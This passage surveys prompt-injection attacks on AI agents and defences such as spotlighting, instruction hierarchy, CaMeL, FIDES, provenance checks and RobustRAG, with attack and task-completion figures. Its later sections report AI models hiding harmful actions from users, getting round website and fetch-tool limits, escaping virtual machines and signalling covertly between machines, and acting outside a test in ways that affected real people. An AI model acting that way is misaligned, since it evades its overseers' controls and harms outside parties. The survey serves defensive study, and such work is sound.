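An agent that opened pages at random would therefore obey a planted instruction about three times in ten million pages. This figure is no better a forecast than the 0.5% figure, because agents don't open pages at random and an attacker will plant the instruction where the target agent is sure to look.

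The search tool also makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed. In one test in *Voluntary Servitude*, the researchers mixed planted pages with ordinary ones and let a search component choose what the model read. The overall success rate was 30% to 57% when the component matched keywords, but 1% to 31% with a more selective component, mainly because the planted page reached the model less often.

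Incident reports can't supply the missing rate, because they depend on who was looking and what those people chose to publish. Researchers focus on products where they expect to find problems, and companies rarely describe their own failures in detail. Successful attacks may also go unreported because nobody notices them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action in the competition, its final message hid this from the user about half the time. In the simulated shop, the agent usually finished the shopping task even when an attack on the user had succeeded, so the user would have had little reason to complain.

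## Tests of content isolation: limiting what web text can make an agent do

Developers can defend an agent against planted instructions by helping the model recognise outside text and ignore any orders in it, or by surrounding the model with ordinary software that limits its actions regardless of what it has read. Most early defences took the first approach.

### Marking outside text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing outside text so that a model can tell it from the user's request. The developer's standing instructions explain the change and tell the model not to obey anything in the changed text. The simplest version puts symbols before and after the text. A second version, datamarking, replaces every space with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole document. A third, encoding,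 rewrites the document in a standard code that large models can read.

The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 documents with a simple planted instruction to reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Placing symbols at the start and end of the document only halved the rate. Datamarking did not worsen performance on four ordinary language tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on encoded text, which only the stronger GPT-4 could read reliably.

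Google tried a similar method on emails, inserting a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the method worked mainly by breaking up the words of the planted instruction. This is less reassuring than if the markers had worked as intended, by helping the model recognize where the text came from.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

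*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI now trains its models to prioritize instructions in a fixed order, given in its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) as system, developer, user, tool. A web page reaches the model through a tool, so any instructions in it rank last.

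OpenAI built a set of training conversations to teach models which messages outrank others. In each one, a high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message is written to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the answer obeys the rule, so the training doesn't depend on another model's judgement. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

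Some of OpenAI's general-ability scores fell, although the company lists the results under the heading "No capability regressions". The share of chats in which a judge preferred the model to the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The new model scored almost perfectly on one of OpenAI's own sets of fixed injection attacks, so OpenAI can no longer use that set to measure whether further training helps.

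### Screening pages with classifiers

A classifier can check a page before the agent reads it and remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. *AutoDojo* tested several such filters, along with other defences, on AgentDojo's tasks. It used a fixed attack and then one adapted over six rounds, in which the only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives attack success rates for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Without any defence, the adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time.

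| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions, with a model judging instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced ordinary task completion by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. A low score against the fixed attack may have little to do with the defence, since that attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

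The filters did worst when the user's request was vague. Adapted attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% of the time when the action depended on the page's content, for example when the user asked the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A filter that detects instructions can't easily distinguish the owner's items on such a list from an attacker's.

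### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences it tested. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

Later work has mostly accepted this criticism. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) confirms that fixed tests overstate protection. It attributes this partly to defences that judge each piece of incoming text without checking whether the agent is still doing the user's task. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked the model's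 answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. Such a check is easy when the program can search for a known secret, but there is no similar way for it to recognise a bad hotel recommendation.

Current models still fail under sustained attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested. The model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget.

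### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind assumed that planted text will sometimes fool a model. They designed CaMeL (2025) to limit what a fooled model can do rather than to recognise such text.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an example. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

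One model, the planner, reads only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. Ordinary software called the interpreter runs the program, and the planner never sees the email.

The interpreter gives the email to another model, the reader, to find the address. The reader has no tools and must return a value of the type the plan calls for, in this case an email address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, the reader may treat it as legitimate but cannot carry it out.

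The reader could still return the wrong address, so the interpreter attaches labels to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the labels record where the value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. Bob's address came from an email that a stranger might have written, so unless the address is already on a trusted list, the assistant asks the user before sending anything.

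Willison had proposed the split between planner and reader in 2023, without the labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show how much the split and the labels each contribute. They sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or a file that the plan would never use, so making the plan in advance is normally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed by changing a value within a legitimate plan, and only the labels can stop it.

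### FIDES: trust labels in a step-by-step agent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data but doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted and has a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines x and y, the result gets these labels:

trusted(x + y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

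readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A typical policy allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

The planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It receives trusted results directly, but for untrusted ones it receives only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool unopened. It can open the placeholder, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks most consequential actions. It can also send a yes-or-no question about the hidden text to a model that has no tools. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer.

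The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o and no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks reduced an ordinary agent's task completion rate from 84% to 42%. With FIDES, the rate was 50%. A better planner helps: the completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% when the researchers used o1, a reasoning model that made fewer mistakes with placeholders.

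Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks, Costa and colleagues count no successful injections against any of their agents. This count excludes a few cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes, including some in which the planted text changed what the agent wrote but not what it did.

### A supplier's page, from request to email

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to summarise a supplier's product page and email the summary to the buyer's manager, whose address is in the request. The policy requires a trusted recipient but lets the message body come from untrusted sources, as Costa and colleagues suggest for messages based on a web search.

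| Step | Labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The planner decides to fetch the page, summarise it and send the summary | Trusted, because it has read only the request | Go ahead |
| The software fetches the page | Untrusted; anyone may read it | Keep the text out of the planner's context |
| A model without tools writes the summary | Untrusted; anyone may read it | Store the summary under a placeholder |
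| The software sends the email | Trusted address, untrusted body | Allow |

If the page contains a hidden instruction to email the company's customer list to an outside address, the list isn't sent, because the plan has no such step and the only model that reads the instruction can't send email.

The labels matter more if the buyer asks the agent to email the contact address on the page. That address is untrusted, so the policy blocks the email or requires the buyer's approval, even if the address is genuine.

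The buyer might also want the supplier's prices compared with a confidential list of what the company pays now. The page is public, but only staff may read the list, so only staff may read the comparison. The agent can send it to the manager, but the policy blocks any attempt to send it to the supplier.

If the page falsely claims that the product has a safety certificate, the summary repeats the claim, and the agent still sends the email because the address is trusted. A stricter policy could also require the email's body to be trusted, but then the agent could never email anything it had learned from the web.

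### How many tasks survive the checks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's published results. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded.

Other teams have since run CaMeL and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 67% of them with one model and 71% with the other when its policy checks were off, but only 37.5% with both when the checks were on. With only 16 tasks, the margin of error is about 27 points either way. On the full set, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the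 most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models.

These figures come from rivals, since *The LLMbda Calculus* and *SecureClaw* each present a competing system and some of *AutoDojo*'s authors designed another. The three papers also used different models and adapted the code to their own tests, and a stricter policy blocks more tasks. Still, three independent results in the same direction are hard to dismiss, and 77% looks like a favourable case.

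The security results hold up better. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most designs of this type have been tested only against fixed attacks, the kind of test that made model-based defences look so strong. They ran an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules and can be added to an existing agent. Progent had cut the fixed attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. But the researchers, whose company builds products on this approach, acknowledge that the agent ran on a small model and that the attack was a single hand-written template. A stronger attack in *AutoDojo* succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent. Progent's use of a language model to write its rules may be one weak point.

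### When the plan has to depend on the page

In many of the lost tasks, the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data. It does in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. A typical banking request is to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy treats the same way as following an injection.

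A planner can prepare for some of this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, by having the planner write out the possible branches before it sees the screen. An agent could also compare hotels this way, with a plan to open three pages, extract the prices and ratings, and pick the cheapest hotel rated above 4. But if the agent reads on one page that the hotel now takes bookings through another site, and the planner didn't foresee this, the plan has no next step, and the agent could continue only by letting the page's text determine what it does next.

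Developers can also permit exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, in which the system treats a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Garby and colleagues built this into their agent, Randori. The planner must declare its exceptions before it has read anything from outside, so injected text can't trigger one. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about sources could have stopped these attacks only by forbidding exceptions for the contents of any outside file, which would also have blocked the payment the user wanted.

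Narisetty and colleagues write that nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure, and they call this the deepest open problem in the field. This limitation is especially serious for web agents, because people often send an agent to the web when they don't know what it will find.

### Missing labels and messages between agents

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nearly every system treats the user's input as trusted, although users paste in text from elsewhere. FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Checking a document's origin before the agent reads it would help, but these systems mostly assume this has already been done.

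The labels also miss some information. They follow a value as the program copies it, but an outsider may learn something from whether a step ran. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, and Garby and colleagues found others.

A larger gap opens when agents hand work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent collected outside text and put it into a message to the next, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The text lost its untrusted label, and a planted instruction reached a planner. The fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the labels attached. On the researchers' test suite, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, only 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the fix. Agents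 completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

### Confirmation and restricted access in products

Commercial agents combine training with simpler limits that don't require labels on every value. OpenAI's agents pause for the user's approval before a purchase, and some of the browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined give the model only a limited description of each page. An agent without access to the user's email can't leak it, but it also couldn't send the supplier summary.

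CaMeL also asks the user about actions that its policy would otherwise block. This works only if the user reads the question. CaMeL's designers, whom Willison quotes, list "user fatigue" among the system's unsolved problems, because people who have to approve many actions start to approve everything. Asking users to confirm each payment may be reasonable, but if they also had to confirm each address an agent finds on the web, they would soon stop reading the requests, and one careless approval is enough for an attack to succeed.

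Few users could write or maintain a policy, so a product would have to come with sensible defaults. An error in those defaults would affect every customer.

### Harms that need no forbidden action

These systems control what an agent does. As Narisetty and colleagues note, they don't stop planted text whose only effect is a misleading answer, and CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this case. The hotel with the inflated rating would still win the comparison. Much of the steering in the simulated shop would probably still work, because the plan allows the agent to choose any product of the type the user asked for.

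Isolation also doesn't replace the filtering of dangerous knowledge. CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's request and protect the user from malicious text written by others. Developers filter weapons-related biology out of training data because the user may intend harm. If such a user asks for a summary of a virology paper, the plan follows the trusted request, the model that reads the paper summarizes it, and the labels allow the answer. The open-book tests in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a model trained on filtered data would still summarize it well.

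The effect on refusals is harder to predict. CaMeL's planner decides whether to go ahead before it has seen any page, so a page can't weaken its refusal. This resembles separating the fetch from the answer, which made most small models somewhat safer in the trials by Nawal and colleagues. But the reader model writes its text with the page in its context, and it may receive only a neutral request for a summary that doesn't show what the user wants it for. It then has less basis for refusing a request that the planner let through. Neither the CaMeL tests nor the FIDES tests measured the effect on refusals.

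Isolation might protect better against some backdoors. A rare cue hidden in a hotel review would reach only the reader, which has no tools, so the command-line backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted could not run any commands. But natural cues, which were far more effective in their tests, appear in the user's own request, which the planner reads. The label checks would still restrict where a corrupted planner could send private data, but a harmful command the planner wrote would carry a trusted label, because the system treats a planner that has read only the user's request as trustworthy. Whether the planner is trustworthy depends partly on its training data.

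## Provenance and source control: knowing where text came from

Content isolation works only if the planner's training data was sound and each incoming document has the right trust label. Both conditions depend on provenance records, which developers can also use to accept or reject text before a model reads it. Screening is easier with training data because developers can hold a file back until they have checked it. But a live page may have no earlier version to compare it with.

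### Fingerprints for files that may change

Carlini and colleagues recommend defending against the lapsed-domain attack by checking each image against its own fingerprint, or hash. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hashes, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. Altering a single pixel changes the hash completely, so someone who buys a lapsed domain can't make a replacement image that passes the check.

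Hashes protect only people who check them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes when the researchers began. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs could check the hashes, and for one of the datasets users had to run the check separately. The researchers therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the download requests they had logged.

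Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. The researchers had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes:

1.1 / 2.9 ≈ 0.38

A developer who checked the hashes would discard 62% of the surviving images, probably nearly all because a website had resized, cropped or re-encoded them. A more tolerant kind of hash ignores small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

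A hash can't show that the original file was sound. If someone planted text on a page before the maintainer computed the hash, the altered page would pass the check. Users also have to trust the maintainer. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of hashes, which would let anyone notice if a maintainer gave different people different lists.

### Snapshots that give editors time

Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies to Wikipedia, random order and a delay. Both would force an attacker to keep false text up for longer.

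If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over a whole day, nobody could predict when an article's turn would come. Editors of the English version took about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. The share of articles protected would be roughly:

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

The unprotected 10% isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% of articles that the team thought an attacker could already have poisoned, because the 10% comes from a simple average and the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious estimate. Although 10% is the larger figure, random order wouldn't necessarily make matters worse, but we can't tell from these figures how much it would help. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore each edit that an editor removes.

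The case for a delay is clearer, since a day adds little time to training that takes months. Wikipedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply only the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. If it accepted corrections from anyone, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would remain.

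These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually undid. An attacker could choose an article or a language with few editors, or make changes that look correct to a human reader.

### Official advice on training data

Security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended hashes and better-timed snapshots in their joint guidance of May 2025, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They also want organisations to record where their data came from and how it moved through their systems, in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. If a poisoned file turns up later, the log should show where it came from and what else came from the same source. (Finding the file doesn't remove its effect from a model that has already learned from it.)

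The agencies are much less confident about general web crawls. Nobody reviews the whole web the way volunteers review Wikipedia, there is no agreed original to hash, and a legitimate page can change completely overnight. The agencies call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image caption only if many websites pair it with the same image. An organisation that can't check its data properly should avoid web crawls until better infrastructure exists.

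Agreement between websites is weak evidence if one group controls them. A simple count of sites could make the Pravda network's claims look well supported.

The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. The 250-document result from Souly and colleagues casts doubt on this.

For pages an agent reads while in use, the guidance offers only the general principle that new data introduced into a model needs the same security standards as training data. Its specific measures for web text all concern datasets, and an agent can't audit a dataset while a user waits for an answer. David C's later advice for the British agency, to concentrate on limiting the damage, is more practical for agents.

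### Signatures on live pages

Publishers can attach a signed record of origin to what they publish. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls these records content credentials. The publisher's software computes a hash of the content, adds information about who made it and how, and signs the record with a secret key. The reader's software checks the signature, then hashes the content again. If someone has changed a sentence since the publisher signed it, the hashes no longer match.

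Content credentials are best known from photographs and video, and the NSA describes them as information bound to a media file. Nobody seems to have published how much web text is signed, but the share is probably very small. An agent that rejected unsigned text would therefore reject most of the web, but if it accepts unsigned text, an attacker doesn't need to forge a signature.

Most websites already have a certificate for encrypted connections, which lets a browser confirm that a page came from a particular domain. An agent could use this to tell a hotel's own website from an imitation at another address. But the certificate doesn't identify who wrote the text, and someone who buys a lapsed domain can get a valid certificate for it.

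Signing every page on the web would not solve the main problems of this subject. The agencies warn in their guidance that content credentials don't establish whether something is true. For example, a hotel owner could put a valid signature on a listing with an inflated rating.

A genuine virology paper would also pass every provenance check, but a developer might have removed it from the training data because it is authentic and accurate. Provenance can help an agent avoid imitations and altered copies, but it can't replace a filter for dangerous knowledge.

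### Approved sites and the strangers who write on them

A company can restrict its agent to a list of approved sites. Choosing the sources in advance restores some of the control that developers have over training data, but it also makes the agent less useful. For example, an AI agent limited to 20 travel booking sites can't find a small hotel that takes reservations only through its own website.

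Approving a site means trusting everyone who can write on it, including a hotel guest who hides a command in a review. Khodayari and colleagues traced nearly a fifth of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample to outside contributors and commenters, and a list of honest site operators would do nothing about these.

Wikipedia would probably be on many approved lists, although almost anyone can edit it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that about 35% of the edits that editors later undid stayed up for more than 30 minutes. An agent reading the live article might see one of these edits. It would see far fewer in a day-old copy with the editors' corrections, but it would also miss a day's news.

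A collection of journal articles has no comment section, so strangers have fewer places to plant text. But a list of reputable sources may still let in knowledge the developer wanted to withhold, since reputable journals publish virology. To keep that out, the developer would have to choose sources by subject as well as reputation. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the exam-leak tests, where a curated medical collection contained the answers.

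### Ten documents, one of them planted

A retrieval system can also limit how much any one document affects an answer, without deciding which documents to trust. In 2024, Xiang and colleagues proposed one such method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), called RobustRAG. Ordinary retrieval puts all the documents into one context, where one of them can contain an instruction to ignore the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately, so a planted document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG then combines the answers by looking for what they have in common.

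Suppose a search for the year a museum opened returns ten documents, one of them planted. Six of the nine honest documents give 1998, two wrongly give 1989, and one gives no year. The attacker does best to support the existing mistake:

votes for 1998 = 6

votes for 1989 = 2 + 1 = 3

The system answers 1998 whatever the planted document contains. More generally, let a be the number of honest documents in the results that support the right answer, b the number that support the most popular wrong answer, and k the number of planted documents. The right answer is certain to win if:

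a > b + k

Each extra planted document also pushes a genuine one out of the top ten. With two planted documents, 1998 still wins by at least 5 votes to 4. With three, it could lose 5 to 4.

This is a simplified version of RobustRAG, which counts keywords in the separate answers or, for longer text, combines the model's predictions word by word. The reasoning is similar, and it gives a stronger kind of assurance than an attack test, which shows only that certain attacks failed. The inequality holds for any text the attacker could write, as long as the number of planted documents stays within the limit.

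The guarantee applies only to questions on which enough honest documents agree, which is where it is least needed. In a data void, such as the invented death of a Danish pilot, there may be no honest document when the user asks. The method also counts documents rather than independent publishers, so an attacker with ten websites may get ten votes.

ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al., 2025) also weighs how trustworthy each source is. It compares the answers drawn from different documents and looks for a large group that don't contradict one another, preferring documents that the search engine ranked higher. This should help when planted pages rank low, but an attacker who can get pages to the top of search results could exploit the same preference.

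Neither method helps much with comparing hotels. Each page describes a different hotel, and perhaps only the hotel's own site gives tonight's rate, so there is nothing to vote on. Many web tasks likewise require the agent to combine facts from different places. Answering from each document separately also takes ten model runs, where ordinary retrieval takes one.

### Stored copies of the web

An agent can search a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. The pages then stay the same until the developer updates the copy, so the developer has time to inspect them and could run its training-data filters over the whole collection before any agent reads a page. Of the measures discussed here, this comes closest to extending curation to the text a model reads during use.

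A developer's saved copy of web pages would still contain any false claims or hidden instructions that the filters missed. It would also be out of date, which may be fine for research on medieval history but not for checking whether a hotel has a room tonight.

OpenAI now has its most advanced models browse and search a cached copy of the web during training, though it adopted this practice for a different reason (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). On 20 September 2026, a model in training got online through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses, and OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days. Two months earlier, its test models had broken into Hugging Face. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, also attributes the decision to a series of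 incidents.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes the change as a containment measure. It notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training, and that research conditions differ from those in which customers use released models. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, again lists containment as the safeguard for the research stage.

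### Anthropic's suspension and the British tests

Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations on 9 October. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that this followed cases in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effect.

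The link-shortening cases also matter for source control. A shortened link hides its destination, so software that enforces an approved list has to check where each link finally leads. It may also have to handle an agent that looks for a way around the list even when no outside attacker has prompted it to.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes more serious behaviour in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard.

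In each case, the developers cut access because of what the models had done online, not what they had read there. These decisions are therefore poor evidence that developers consider live web text a threat to their curation of training data. OpenAI's stored copy does stop outsiders from changing a page between training runs, but nothing in the company's explanation suggests that this was the purpose.

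A stored copy controls what a model reads only if the model can't leave the closed environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the new set-up, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some escaped from the small virtual machines meant to confine them, and others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the affected open-source projects and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It says the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The tests still need some outside connections to run and be monitored.

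OpenAI intends to keep the rule until better safeguards are in place. The rule applies to training, and Anthropic's suspension applies to internal evaluations, so neither prevents a customer's agent from opening a live page.
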